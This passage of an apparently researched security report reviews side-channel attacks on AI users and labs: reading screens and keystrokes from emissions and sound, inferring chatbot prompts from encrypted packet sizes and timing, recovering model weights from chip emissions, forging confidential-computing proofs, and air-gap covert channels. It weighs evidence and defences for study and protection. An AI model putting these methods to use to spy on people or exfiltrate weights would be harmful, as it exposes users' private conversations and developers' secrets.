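| Fernández and colleagues | HDMI monitor | Close, no figure given | Software-defined radio, amplifier | Resolution, similar pages | 30% of characters at best |
| Erdeljan and Kuhn | HDMI-to-DVI cable | 12 m, corridor | Laboratory signal analyser | Approximate pixel rate | Some words readable, no rate given |
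| Hyeda and colleagues | VGA monitor | 45 cm, masonry wall | Software-defined radio, television antenna | Resolution, voting page | Vote readable, no rate given |
| Isaluski and colleagues | VGA monitor | 20 cm | Software-defined radio, television antenna | Resolution | Frame rate correct, reading not measured |

### Recognising a known page and reading an unknown one

The low error rate for phones and the high one for Deep-TEMPEST come from different tasks. Liu and colleagues' network chose between ten digits, whose position and font were known in advance. Random guesses would have been right 10% of the time. An attacker trying to read unpublished research from a screen's emissions has no such list of possible answers.

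Recognition is still useful to a spy, since it could reveal which candidate a voter chose, or perhaps that an engineer opened a particular login page. Several of the experiments tested something closer to recognition than to reading. Hyeda and colleagues recovered a two-digit number in large type on a page they already had. Fernández and colleagues came closest to measuring how well an eavesdropper can read unfamiliar text, but they tested their network on the kinds of pages it had trained on. When they simulated random text in 147 fonts, many of them new to the network, its error rate rose from about 30% to 49%. Training it briefly on 500 more images brought the rate back to 30%, so an eavesdropper who can guess the developer's fonts can train the network on them in advance.

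### What would change in a real office

Ordinary interior walls offer little protection. Kuhn estimated that each plasterboard wall weakened the signal by 2 to 3 decibels, so three walls weakened it less than the increase in distance from 3 to 10 metres did. Masonry should block more, but Hyeda and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much because their antenna was too close.

A room full of identical monitors may not give much protection either. Van Eck found that even two monitors of the same model leaked most strongly at different frequencies, and concluded that crowding terminals together was "not a real solution". Their frame rates also differ very slightly, so when an eavesdropper averages at exactly one monitor's rate, the pictures from the others drift and blur. These findings cast doubt on the Congressional Research Service's advice to rely on many machines masking one another,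 at least for screens. However, none of the experiments in the table used rows of identical HDMI monitors, and Kuhn sometimes had to pick the right frame rate by hand because of other video signals nearby.

An eavesdropper who doesn't know the model of the monitor can try the standard settings. HDMI 1.4 has only 64 combinations of resolution and timing, and HDMI 2.0 has 197, according to Fernández and colleagues. Their network did badly when they changed the resolution, with half the characters wrong in one example, but an attacker could train a separate network for each common setting.

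Small text is a more serious obstacle. Deep-TEMPEST restored large letters better than small ones, and code editors usually show small ones. A 4K monitor sends pixels about four times as fast as a full-HD one, which leaves even fewer samples for each letter.

Developers who use a laptop without an external monitor are probably harder to spy on, but there is little evidence for this. The Toshiba laptop Kuhn tested is now very old, and most current laptops connect the panel through a version of DisplayPort, which encodes the picture differently. Bari, Roy Chowdhury and Sen cite a 2019 study that recovered text from both DVI and DisplayPort at 1 metre in a radio-quiet test chamber and concluded that DisplayPort was safer. External HDMI cables are a clearer risk. In later work on repaired cables, Bari and colleagues could detect an HDMI cable before they cut it.

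### Defences and attackers who adapt to them

A shielded cable is the cheapest improvement. Bari, Roy Chowdhury and Sen found that unshielded HDMI cables generally emitted much more than shielded ones, but that a second layer of shielding made almost no difference. They could still detect emissions from shielded cables, and they didn't test whether anyone could read a screen from those emissions. Shielding a whole room is much more effective but far more expensive.

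Blurring the edges of letters can make an analogue screen harder to eavesdrop on. In Kuhn's 2002 experiment, removing the finest 30% of the detail reduced the strongest emissions by 12 decibels without bothering the user much, so an eavesdropper would have to come three times closer. An attacker can't easily get around this, because the signal itself is weaker. But blurring may do little for HDMI, because it works only when the signal follows the brightness of the picture.

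Choosing special colours is less reliable. Kuhn found pairs of text and background colours that made text on the laptop almost unreadable with the receiver tuned to 350 MHz, but some of it became readable again when he retuned to 285 MHz.

Small random changes to the colours worked better. Kuhn randomised the least important bits of each pixel, and the text disappeared from the received picture at both frequencies. Averaging doesn't remove this noise because it repeats with every frame, just like the text. But the computer has to choose new random bits each time it draws a letter. If it reuses the same pattern for every "e", every "e" still looks the same to the eavesdropper.

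Fernández and colleagues tried something similar against their neural network. Noise too faint for the user to notice made most of the text illegible in their example, and a background that gradually changed from light to dark made the network fail completely. But they had trained the network only on ordinary screens. Brief retraining had been enough to deal with unfamiliar fonts, so it might also overcome a predictable background. Random noise should be harder to learn, though nobody has shown that it would stop a network trained on noisy screens.

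Encrypting the picture on its way to the screen would be a stronger defence. Kuhn pointed out that HDCP, an encryption system meant to stop people copying films, would also make the cable's emissions unreadable. Even fairly weak encryption might be enough, because the eavesdropper receives only a noisy, incomplete copy of the signal. Liu and colleagues suggest encryption for phones too, but warn that the panel could still leak the picture after decrypting it.

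A screen could also store the picture and receive only changes from the computer. The cable would then stop repeating the same frame, so an eavesdropper would have few repeated frames to average. Some laptops already do this to save power when the picture is still, but none of the experiments in the table measured how much protection it gives.

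## Experiments on recovering what is typed

A login page shows dots instead of the password, so even a perfect copy of the screen wouldn't reveal it. An eavesdropper has to get it from the keyboard, which gives off radio waves and sound. A keystroke doesn't repeat as a screen's picture does, but the eavesdropper only has to identify which of about a hundred keys was pressed.

### Radio signals from the keyboard

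To save wiring, manufacturers connect the keys in a grid of columns and rows. A small chip sends a pulse down each column in turn and checks the rows for a pressed key. When it finds one, it pauses to report the key to the computer, which delays the next pulse. Vuagnoux and Pasini (2009), in *Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations of Wired and Wireless Keyboards*, picked up these pulses by radio and used the delay to work out which column the key was in. On one keyboard, this left about five possible letters or digits for each keystroke. For an eight-character password of lower-case letters and digits, it would cut the possibilities from 2.8 trillion to about half a million. An attacker could not try that many on a login page that locks after a few wrong attempts, but could test them all offline after also stealing the website's scrambled copy of the password.

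Older keyboards with a round PS/2 plug leak more. They send each key to the computer as a binary number, with a clock signal to mark each bit. The voltage falls about ten times faster than it rises, so an eavesdropper mainly picks up the falls. The falls alone can't distinguish E from G, 3 or 6, but the clock's pulses are stronger when the data wire is at high voltage, which reveals the remaining bits.

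All 12 keyboards in the study, bought between 2001 and 2008, leaked in at least one way, but Vuagnoux and Pasini could identify exact keys only on the PS/2 keyboards and some laptops. On the two USB keyboards and the wireless one, they could identify only the column. Few developers use PS/2 keyboards today, so the study's most impressive results are weak evidence about current equipment.

Those results also depended on the building. In an office full of running computers, the better method recovered at least 95% of keystrokes from 3 to 7.5 metres away, depending on the keyboard. The often-quoted range of 20 metres comes from a block of flats, with the keyboard on the fifth floor and the antenna in the basement. The building's electrical earth wiring carried the signal, and the researchers couldn't get stable measurements there. A portable version, with a copper wire hidden under the attacker's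 clothes, worked at distances under 2 metres.

Vuagnoux and Pasini write that "a few agencies" confirmed that this kind of attack had worked in practice on older keyboards since the 1980s. Their account is second-hand and could refer to tests, but public statements that anyone has used the attack outside academic research are rare.

### A repaired USB keyboard

Bari and colleagues, whose work on repaired cables is described earlier, also tried to read keystrokes from a Dell USB keyboard after cutting and resoldering one of its data wires. They tested 70 different keystrokes, counting capitals separately. On an open driveway, they identified every key from up to 3 metres away. The range was 9.4 metres outside a building and 12 metres in an office corridor, behind a 14-centimetre wall. The corridor and nearby electronics probably helped the signal travel.

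These distances overstate the range of a real attack. The keyboard's message lasts only about 80 millionths of a second, and the researchers used probes wired to the keyboard to trigger the recording. A spy in the corridor would have to detect the message from the radio signal alone, as Vuagnoux and Pasini did in their main experiments. The researchers also tested only one keyboard, with a deliberately damaged cable.

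The program identified each key by comparing the radio signal with a pattern recorded from the same keyboard's wires. An attacker could probably prepare the patterns on another keyboard of the same type instead, because USB keyboards follow a common standard and send the same code whoever presses the key. The sound of typing, by contrast, changes with the keyboard and to some extent with the typist.

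### Telling keys apart by sound and rhythm

The sound of a keystroke depends partly on where the key sits, because each position makes the laptop's body vibrate slightly differently. In most experiments, a program learns these differences from recordings in which the researchers know which key made each sound. If there are two microphones, the tiny difference between the times a click reaches them can also help locate the key.

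Typing rhythm also gives clues to what is typed, because some pairs of letters take longer to type than others. *Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (2024) predicted words typed by 20 people, using samples of each person's typing. The success rate depended on how much each person's rhythm varied, so an attacker can't expect the same result with every target.

Researchers usually credit Asonov and Agrawal (2004) with the first attack to use a keyboard's sound. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad report in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (2023) that the pair attacked the thick plastic keyboards of the time, a cash machine's keypad and a telephone, but only two keys of a laptop. Two later groups who tried neural networks could not reproduce the 2004 results.

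Harrison and colleagues had much more success with a laptop. They pressed each of 36 keys on a MacBook Pro 25 times, with an iPhone recording from 17 centimetres away. They trained a neural network on most of the recordings and tested it on 180 others. It identified 95% correctly, and 93% when they recorded through Zoom.

The experiment was far easier than a real attack. The researchers trained and tested the network on the same laptop, and they pressed each key 25 times in a row instead of typing text. Each key had its own recording, so the network may have learned to recognise background noise as well as the key. In the Zoom test, the victim was the only person in the meeting and the recording was made on the victim's own laptop, so the sound never had to reach a listener over the internet. The program also adjusted its sensitivity until it found the right number of keystrokes, a number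 an eavesdropper wouldn't know.

### Keyboards the attacker has never heard

In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards to measure how much an unfamiliar keyboard reduces accuracy. One ordinary neural network identified 95.3% of keys on keyboards it had trained on, but only 58.1% on new ones. It had learned the sound of particular keyboards as well as the differences between keys.

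The researchers' own system, DECKER, filters out each keyboard's characteristic resonance. During training, it also discourages the network from retaining information that identifies the keyboard. This raised accuracy on new keyboards to 81.3%; accuracy on familiar ones was 98.9%. The researchers knew from a log when each key was pressed. When they added errors of up to 20 milliseconds to these times, to imitate those an eavesdropper might make, accuracy on new keyboards fell to 75.4%.

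Typing is harder still to recover from the sound of a call. Maurya's master's thesis, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026), tested sound sent through Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet. The best network for identifying single keys got 50.9% right with typists and keyboards absent from its training data. According to Maurya, many earlier figures are too high because researchers often divide their recordings at random, which puts the same keyboards in both the training data and the test.

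### Solving typed English like a cipher

An attacker trying to recover ordinary English text may not need labelled recordings. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, treated the sounds much like a simple cipher. Their program groups similar clicks without knowing which letter each group stands for. A language model trained on English text then estimates the letters from their context. A larger model corrects the result, and the program uses the more reliable corrections to improve its groups. It repeats this 50 times.

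The researchers tested four laptops and three business-like emails, with a phone beside the laptop. They scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means an exact copy and 0.9 means roughly one character in ten needs correcting. With 150 keystrokes, about two lines of text, the average score was 0.941. With 100 keystrokes it was 0.442, because that was too little text to work out the letters. Two older methods scored below 0.4 with 150 keystrokes, even with the same larger model correcting their output.

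A contact microphone, which picks up vibrations instead of airborne sound, usually reached about 0.9 with 150 to 250 keystrokes, from 3 metres away on the same desk or through a wall. Calls on Meet, Teams and Zoom gave similar results with 200 to 250 keystrokes, although one laptop needed more on Meet. Okada and colleagues turned off noise suppression for these calls.

This is the most worrying of the sound experiments for an AI researcher, because the attacker needs no earlier recording of the victim's keyboard. Someone explaining an unpublished method to a colleague or a chatbot would easily type 150 characters. The attack wasn't fully automatic, because a person picked out one press of the space bar by ear and could correct the program's list of keystrokes. The typing was also fairly slow, at a median of about 37 words a minute, and faster typing could make the clicks overlap. The main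 tests used only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops, so they don't show whether the method can recover code.

### From single keys to a whole password

A password is useful only if every character is right. If a system recovers each key independently with 95% accuracy, the chance of getting all 16 characters of a password is

0.95^16 ≈ 0.44

or 44%. The chance of exactly one mistake is 16 × 0.05 × 0.95^15, or about 37%. So if the attacker could always correct a single mistake, the chance of success would rise to 81%.

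A few extra guesses can achieve much of this. The program gives a probability for every key, so the attacker can start with the character whose predicted key has the lowest probability and try the second most likely key instead. If the second choice is always right when the first is wrong, 16 further guesses are enough to correct any single mistake. In practice it won't always be right, but mistakes follow a pattern. In the phone recordings by Harrison and colleagues, five of the nine wrong predictions were keys next to the correct one.

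The table applies the same calculation to the accuracies measured on familiar and unfamiliar keyboards.

| Test | Single keys correct | All 16 correct | At most one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, same laptop | 95% | 44% | 81% |
| Maurya and colleagues, DECKER on new keyboards | 81.3% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Maurya and colleagues, ordinary network on new keyboards | 58.1% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
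| Maurya, calls with new typists and keyboards | 50.9% | 0.002% | 0.03% |

A fall from 95% to 81% for single keys therefore makes a correct first guess of a whole password about twelve times less likely. Real errors are not independent, however. Maurya and colleagues report that DECKER on its own got 42.6% of sentences exactly right, although independent errors at its 81.3% accuracy would put a mistake in nearly every 40-character sentence. Its mistakes may be concentrated in a few difficult recordings. If so, other victims would be at greater risk than the table suggests.

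People also type the same password repeatedly. An attacker with three recordings at 95% accuracy could choose, for each position, the key that appears at least twice. If the errors were independent, this would recover the whole password 89% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the program kept confusing the same two keys.

As with text read from a screen, context can correct errors in prose ("hwllo" is almost certainly "hello") but not in a random password. With GPT-4's help, DECKER got 72.8% of sentences exactly right. Language models raised its success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords of the kind people invent, but by no more than 2 or 3 for random ones. Maurya and colleagues don't give the success rates before this improvement, so it is unclear how often the attack recovers either kind of password.

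Capital letters add some protection, but perhaps less than they used to. In 2023, Harrison and colleagues knew of no study that had detected from sound when someone released the shift key while typing. Okada and colleagues' program found all 12 presses and 12 releases of the shift key in one recording of English text. It could use the surrounding words as clues, which a random password wouldn't provide.

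### Why a keylogger is usually cheaper

A software keylogger is malware that records keystrokes inside the computer. It captures every key correctly in any language, and the attacker can copy it to thousands of machines without going near them. An eavesdropper needs a microphone or antenna within range of each victim, or access to the audio of the victim's calls.

The equipment for eavesdropping on the sound of typing is cheap. A phone can make the recording, and DECKER, running on an ordinary Apple laptop, can identify about 430 keystrokes a second. Picking up a keyboard's radio emissions takes more specialised equipment, including the fast oscilloscope that Vuagnoux and Pasini used, but a state could easily afford it. Staff would probably cost more than equipment, because people have to get the equipment into position and work on one target at a time.

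Eavesdropping on typing therefore makes the most sense when the computer is well protected, or when the attacker is already in the same call or café as the victim.

### Countermeasures

Several researchers have tried to hide the sound of typing during calls. Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adding fake keystrokes to the outgoing sound worked better than adding white noise, which software can often remove. Another study slightly distorted the sound whenever someone typed. The distortion made one method of analysis no better than guessing but barely affected another, so an attacker could switch methods.

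Muting the microphone is simpler and stops the leak through the call, but a phone on the desk can still pick up the typing. Strong noise suppression should help too, though neither Harrison and colleagues nor Okada and colleagues tested it. The 93% result on Zoom shows that the lowest suppression setting isn't enough.

Background noise blocks some of these attacks better than others. In tests with one laptop and one text, Okada and colleagues found that recorded chatter at 60 decibels, about the level of normal conversation, defeated the contact microphone on the desk. Steady noise at the same level hardly affected it. The microphone on the wall failed with either kind of noise at 50 decibels. On a Meet call, chatter at 60 decibels defeated the attack when the attacker had 200 keystrokes, but with 300 the score rose back to 0.97. A busy office is therefore not a reliable defence against someone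 who can listen for longer.

Touch typing may also help. In an older study that Harrison and colleagues cite, it reduced the share of keys recognised from 64% to 40%. That would make a random password much safer, but a language model might still recover some ordinary typed text.

Against radio eavesdropping, Bari and colleagues advise very sensitive sites to replace a damaged cable rather than rely on foil. Vuagnoux and Pasini suggest two defences that they did not test. One is to shield the whole keyboard, which a manufacturer told them would at least double its price. The other is to scan the keyboard's columns in random order, so that a delayed pulse would no longer reveal which column the pressed key is in.

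A password manager that fills in the password avoids the problem for most logins because there are no keystrokes to record. The developer still has to type the manager's own password at times, and usually the laptop's. A hardware login key, a small device that proves its presence to the website, protects an account even if someone overhears its password, because the eavesdropper would also need the device. This works only if the website requires the key and doesn't accept the password alone as a fallback. A thief who later takes the laptop could still use a captured laptop password, and a login key doesn't protect an email or chatbot prompt that someone has overheard.

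## Experiments on AI chips, encrypted chatbot traffic and machines kept off the network

A prompt can also leak after it has left the keyboard. Chatbots encrypt their traffic, but anyone watching the connection can see the size and timing of each packet. A state can monitor traffic from an internet provider on its own territory without going near the user, so this leak could affect far more people than an antenna or a microphone could.

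### Reading a reply from the lengths of its words

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most chatbots send each token as soon as it is ready so the user can start reading at once. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides a packet's contents but lengthens it by only a fixed amount, so a longer token makes a longer packet.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, examined 16 AI services and found 11 of them vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude. ChatGPT and Copilot sent the whole reply so far with every new token, so an eavesdropper could find each token's length by subtraction:

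t_i = |m_i| − |m_(i−1)|

Here |m_i| is the size of the i-th message and t_i is the number of characters in the i-th token. The sentence "I have an itchy rash." might give the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1, because most tokens include the space before the word. After the first word, a token of length 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark, which helps the eavesdropper divide the reply into sentences.

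Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. Even if only two nouns are missing from a sentence, one of four letters and one of five, there are about 800,000 ways to complete it. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the choice by training a language model to translate lengths into English. They trained it on hundreds of thousands of replies from GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because chatbots reuse stock phrases. They also gave it each recovered sentence as context for the next.

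They reported reconstructing 29% of replies accurately and learning the topic of 55%, but both figures are for roughly the opening sentence of a reply. For whole replies, the program came very close to the wording in only 5% and got the topic in 38%. The test for the topic was also lenient. In one "success", the program produced "weight loss and inflammation" where the reply said "mental focus and productivity". Still, the opening sentence often repeats the user's question, so it can be the most revealing part.

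On traffic from working services, the program correctly identified the topic of 18% to 53% of opening sentences. It did worst on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, because the API sent tokens in pairs. When the researchers trained the program on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, its success rate fell from 55% to 5%. An eavesdropper therefore needs to know the chatbot's style, but can learn it by using the chatbot.

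### Picking out one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of packets, which is easier than recovering the words. They put 100 versions of a question about it to 28 models, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested the programs on 20 versions not used in training.

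A score of 100% means that a program finds every conversation on the topic and raises no false alarms. The best program scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. It scored 91% for Claude 3 Haiku, 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% for the most resistant model, Amazon's Nova Lite.

False alarms matter here because very few of a chatbot's users ask about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or considered a case in which about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. They estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and half of them for eight of those models.

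These projections are less certain than they look. The share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic is

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

where r is the share of target conversations found and f is the share of unrelated conversations flagged by mistake. The published figures fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among 2,300 would reduce the precision from 100% to about 10%, even if the program found half of the target conversations. Several models' results do fall from 100% to 10.5% in this way. A test of this size can't show that an eavesdropper would raise no false alarms among 10,000 conversations, and Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's own account of the research, warns that the projections are limited by the data.

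Money laundering was also a convenient test topic, because all 100 questions were so similar that the replies probably were too. Conversations about political dissent or unpublished training methods would vary much more. But an intelligence service already watching one AI researcher doesn't have to pick that person out of 10,000 strangers, and it can watch for months.

### The fixes and how well they work

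After the 2024 attack, the internet company Cloudflare started adding text of random length to each message, which hides token lengths. OpenAI and xAI fixed the Whisper Leak problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral did so by adding random text. Other providers declined to change anything or never answered McDonald and Bar Or.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, and none removed the leak. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, adding random text reduced the eavesdropper's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Fake packets also double or triple the traffic.

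Microsoft still considers the attack "no longer a practical risk" after its own fix. This is plausible despite the high remaining score, because when the topic is rare, a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms. Even before the fixes, the projections for one model with a score of 93.4% were reliable only if the eavesdropper accepted finding just 5% of the target conversations. But Microsoft was judging its own product, and nobody has shown that a patient eavesdropper with more data would do equally badly.

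Adding random text to replies hides sizes but not timing. Many providers speed up replies with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Predictable passages arrive in bigger bursts because more of the guesses are right. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes how an eavesdropper can use this pattern to infer what a user asked. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, the attack identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent more than 75% of the time. With the model set to vary its replies more, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. As with the screen experiments, recognising one of 50 known prompts is much easier than reading a new one.

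*NetEcho*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), is the most serious challenge to the fixes. They concentrated on APIs and the apps that other companies build on them. They did not attack the chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which they considered well protected because these group tokens and pad the packets. A third-party app may receive a protected reply from OpenAI and then pass it to the user one token at a time, which undoes the protection.

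Zhang and colleagues first used each app to build a database of conversations and their traffic patterns. For a victim's conversation, their program looked up similar patterns, wrote a reply with matching token lengths and guessed the question. It then sent its guesses to the app, compared the resulting traffic with the victim's, and tried again. It picked the right medical topic from a list of ten 98% of the time with DeepSeek's chatbot and 73% of the time with OpenAI's API.

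They also report recovering the text of 95% of conversations, but they counted a conversation as recovered if it was 50% similar to the original. In the medical test, the questions the program had merely looked up already averaged 94% similarity in meaning, because all the questions followed a template. Character-by-character similarity is more informative. For legal replies from DeepSeek's chatbot, it rose from 42% for the looked-up text to 90% for the reconstruction, but for medical replies it reached only 45%. The method can therefore recover wording in a narrow field with standard phrases, but it would probably do much worse on a conversation about a new research idea.

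*SkillWatermark* (2026) similarly concludes that padding and grouping have made the 2024 attack ineffective, but that reconstruction remains possible in fields such as medicine and law. An eavesdropper is therefore fairly unlikely to read the exact words of a conversation with a leading company's own chatbot, but more likely to guess the topic. Small apps are riskier, and their users usually can't tell how the app sends its replies.

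Microsoft advises people to avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, use a VPN, or choose services that send the whole reply at once. A VPN hides from the local network which service a person is using, but by itself it does little to change the sizes and timing of packets.

### Watching an agent at work

Coding agents send and receive far more than a person typing questions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent sessions, including some with Claude Code. Their best program was right 72.7% of the time about which of five kinds of work the agent was doing, while always guessing the most common kind would have been right about a third of the time. Claude Code searched the web through the model's provider but contacted websites directly when it opened pages. Li and colleagues hid the addresses from their programs, but a real eavesdropper would often see them,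 and a list of the sites an agent visits could reveal more about a project than the packet sizes do.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran open models on their own servers. Their program correctly identified which of ten models had written a reply in 97.7% of cases, which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent in 76.7% of cases, and which of ten tasks a team of agents was working on in up to 90.7% of cases. They used only 60 prompts and repeated each one many times, so the program may partly have learned to recognise particular prompts. It also always chose from a complete list of the possible answers.

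Keeping such a system working takes effort. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the observer needs a place on the network path and a separately trained program for each agent and provider, and still gets only a probable answer. That may deter a company looking for unapproved software among its staff, but a state that taps cables has already done much of the work.

### Recovering a model from a chip's emissions

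A chip's power use and radio emissions also depend on what it is calculating. A model's structure (the number, type and size of its layers) is the easiest thing to recover, because different layers use the chip differently. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) did this with the magnetic signals from a graphics chip (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. In 2025 Kurian, Dubey and colleagues did it for Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for devices such as cameras, and reported 99.91% accuracy for their method, TPUXtract. A thief who knows the structure still has to train the model, which is most of the expense.

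Recovering the weights is harder. The attacker records the chip's emissions many times while it processes known inputs. For every value a weight could have, the attacker calculates how many bits inside the chip would change with each input. Changing more bits uses more power, so the right value is the one whose calculated changes best match the recordings. An eight-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all.

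*BarraCUDA* (2023) showed that this works on a GPU made for small devices, though it took millions of recordings. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer because it added up the predicted power use of many calculations that share a weight. The researchers held a probe against the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Most weights took a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer. The researchers could also set some of the inputs to zero so that only one weight affected each result. An attacker can't do this with a chatbot, because the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers before using it.

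Horvath and colleagues then moved to a more realistic target, a desktop GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. With an antenna 1 metre away behind glass, they could easily see how many tokens the model was producing. They also tried to recover a weight, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it and using two million recordings. They tested this on three weights, each with 5,106 possible values. Their attack ranked the correct value first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They describe the long-distance attack as "not yet practical".

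This is very far from copying a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights has about 3.5 billion times as many as the layer that Horvath and colleagues recovered. That ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one set of recordings can help recover many weights. But a large model is spread across many chips in metal cases, and those chips process many users' requests at once. An attacker who could hold a probe against each chip would have easier ways to steal the weights.

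The attack is a greater danger to AI on devices used outside the developer's building, such as drones, because a state can buy or capture one and measure its chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Companies that change only a small part of an open model are also more exposed than those that train their own, because the attacker only needs to recover that part.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

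Confidential computing uses processor features to keep data encrypted in memory and to prove which code is running. A company could use it to run a secret model in someone else's data centre. The processor signs the proof with its own key, and the company checks it before sending the key that decrypts the model's weights.

In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks on this protection. Both use a small circuit board that sits between the memory and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker using TEE.fail can therefore record the encrypted memory, see when a value repeats, and eventually work out secrets from the pattern. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

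The TEE.fail researchers extracted the complete key that Intel's system uses to certify its proofs, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). They built their equipment for less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge a proof and might trick a model's owner into sending the weights to an unprotected machine. The researchers also showed that forged proofs could defeat Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips. Unlike the attacks on emissions, this attack could expose a whole model at once, whatever its size.

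The attacker has to open the server, which is hard in a guarded building that the AI company controls. But companies turn to confidential computing largely because they don't control the building or don't trust the people in it. A state could also install the board while the server is being shipped, as the NSA did with its implants. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. Fixing the weakness would require new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time. Intel once sold consumer processors that did this, but dropped the feature partly because it was slow.

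Attackers may not even need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a way to use only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. The researchers exploited one flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor and others to read the secret stored there.

### Sending data out of a machine with no network

A model owner may instead keep the most valuable machines off the network. Malware can still get in through an insider, stolen credentials or physical access, as Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel notes in *DiskFiltration* (2016). It then needs a covert channel to get data out. In the simplest kind, the malware makes part of the computer emit a brief signal to send a 1 and no signal to send a 0.

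Guri has found many parts that malware can use in this way. *RAMBO* (2024) and *AIR-FI* (2020) use radio signals from the computer's memory. AIR-FI's signals are in the Wi-Fi band, so ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can pick them up. *COVID-bit* (2022) varies the load on the processor, which changes the power supply's emissions. It needs no special privileges, and a smartphone can receive the signal. DiskFiltration uses the noise of a hard drive's moving arm, so it doesn't work on the solid-state drives in most current laptops. *aIR-Jumper* (2017) blinks security cameras' infrared lights, which are invisible to people, and can also receive commands through the cameras.

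The time a transmission takes is the number of bits divided by the number sent each second. An encryption key often has 256 bits, so at 100 bits a second it takes

256 / 100 = 2.56 seconds

A terabyte is enough for about 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. It contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so at the same speed it takes

8 × 10^12 / 100 = 8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,500 years

| Experiment | Signal | Greatest distance | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
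|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Radio, from memory | 7 m, less at full speed | Up to 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| COVID-bit | Radio, from the power supply | About 2 m | Up to 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| AIR-FI | Radio, from memory | Several metres | Up to 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| aIR-Jumper | Infrared, from a camera | Tens of metres | 20 per camera | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
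| DiskFiltration | Sound, from a hard drive | 2 m | 3 | 85 seconds | 85,000 years |

Even a channel a hundred times faster than RAMBO would take two and a half years to send a terabyte, and a receiver would have to stay in place the whole time. Proposals to limit how much data can leave an AI facility's network are based on the same arithmetic.

Small secrets, however, can be sent quickly. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a stolen backup, needs only the key, and even DiskFiltration could send that in a minute and a half. Research ideas can also be short. A page of 3,000 characters takes four minutes to send at 100 bits a second.

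Guri's experiments show that the signals exist and how fast they can carry data, but he controlled both the transmitter and the receiver. A spy has to infect the machine and also get a receiver within a few metres, perhaps by hacking an employee's phone. There is little sign that spies use this method. In 2021, ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. A USB drive can carry a terabyte out of the building in someone's pocket, so controlling drives protects the weights far more than blocking radio signals does. Keeping phones out of the room is still an easy way to protect the keys.

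### Which secrets are most exposed

For most AI users and independent researchers, the traffic leak matters most, because a state can exploit it from a distance to learn what they are asking about. Companies that put models into products are more at risk from a buyer measuring the chip. A frontier laboratory's weights are most at risk when they run on servers that other people can open, since a single forged proof could release all of them. Covert channels mainly threaten the laboratory's keys and short documents.

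## Expert estimates of which attacks a state could carry out

Experiments can show that an attack works, but not which attackers have the people, money and patience to use it against an AI company. Public estimates of this come mostly from expert opinion, much of which uses the OC and SL scales from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### How RAND gathered its estimates

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. With their help, RAND listed ways to steal model weights, which it calls attack vectors. It included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several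 experts vouched for secret cases.

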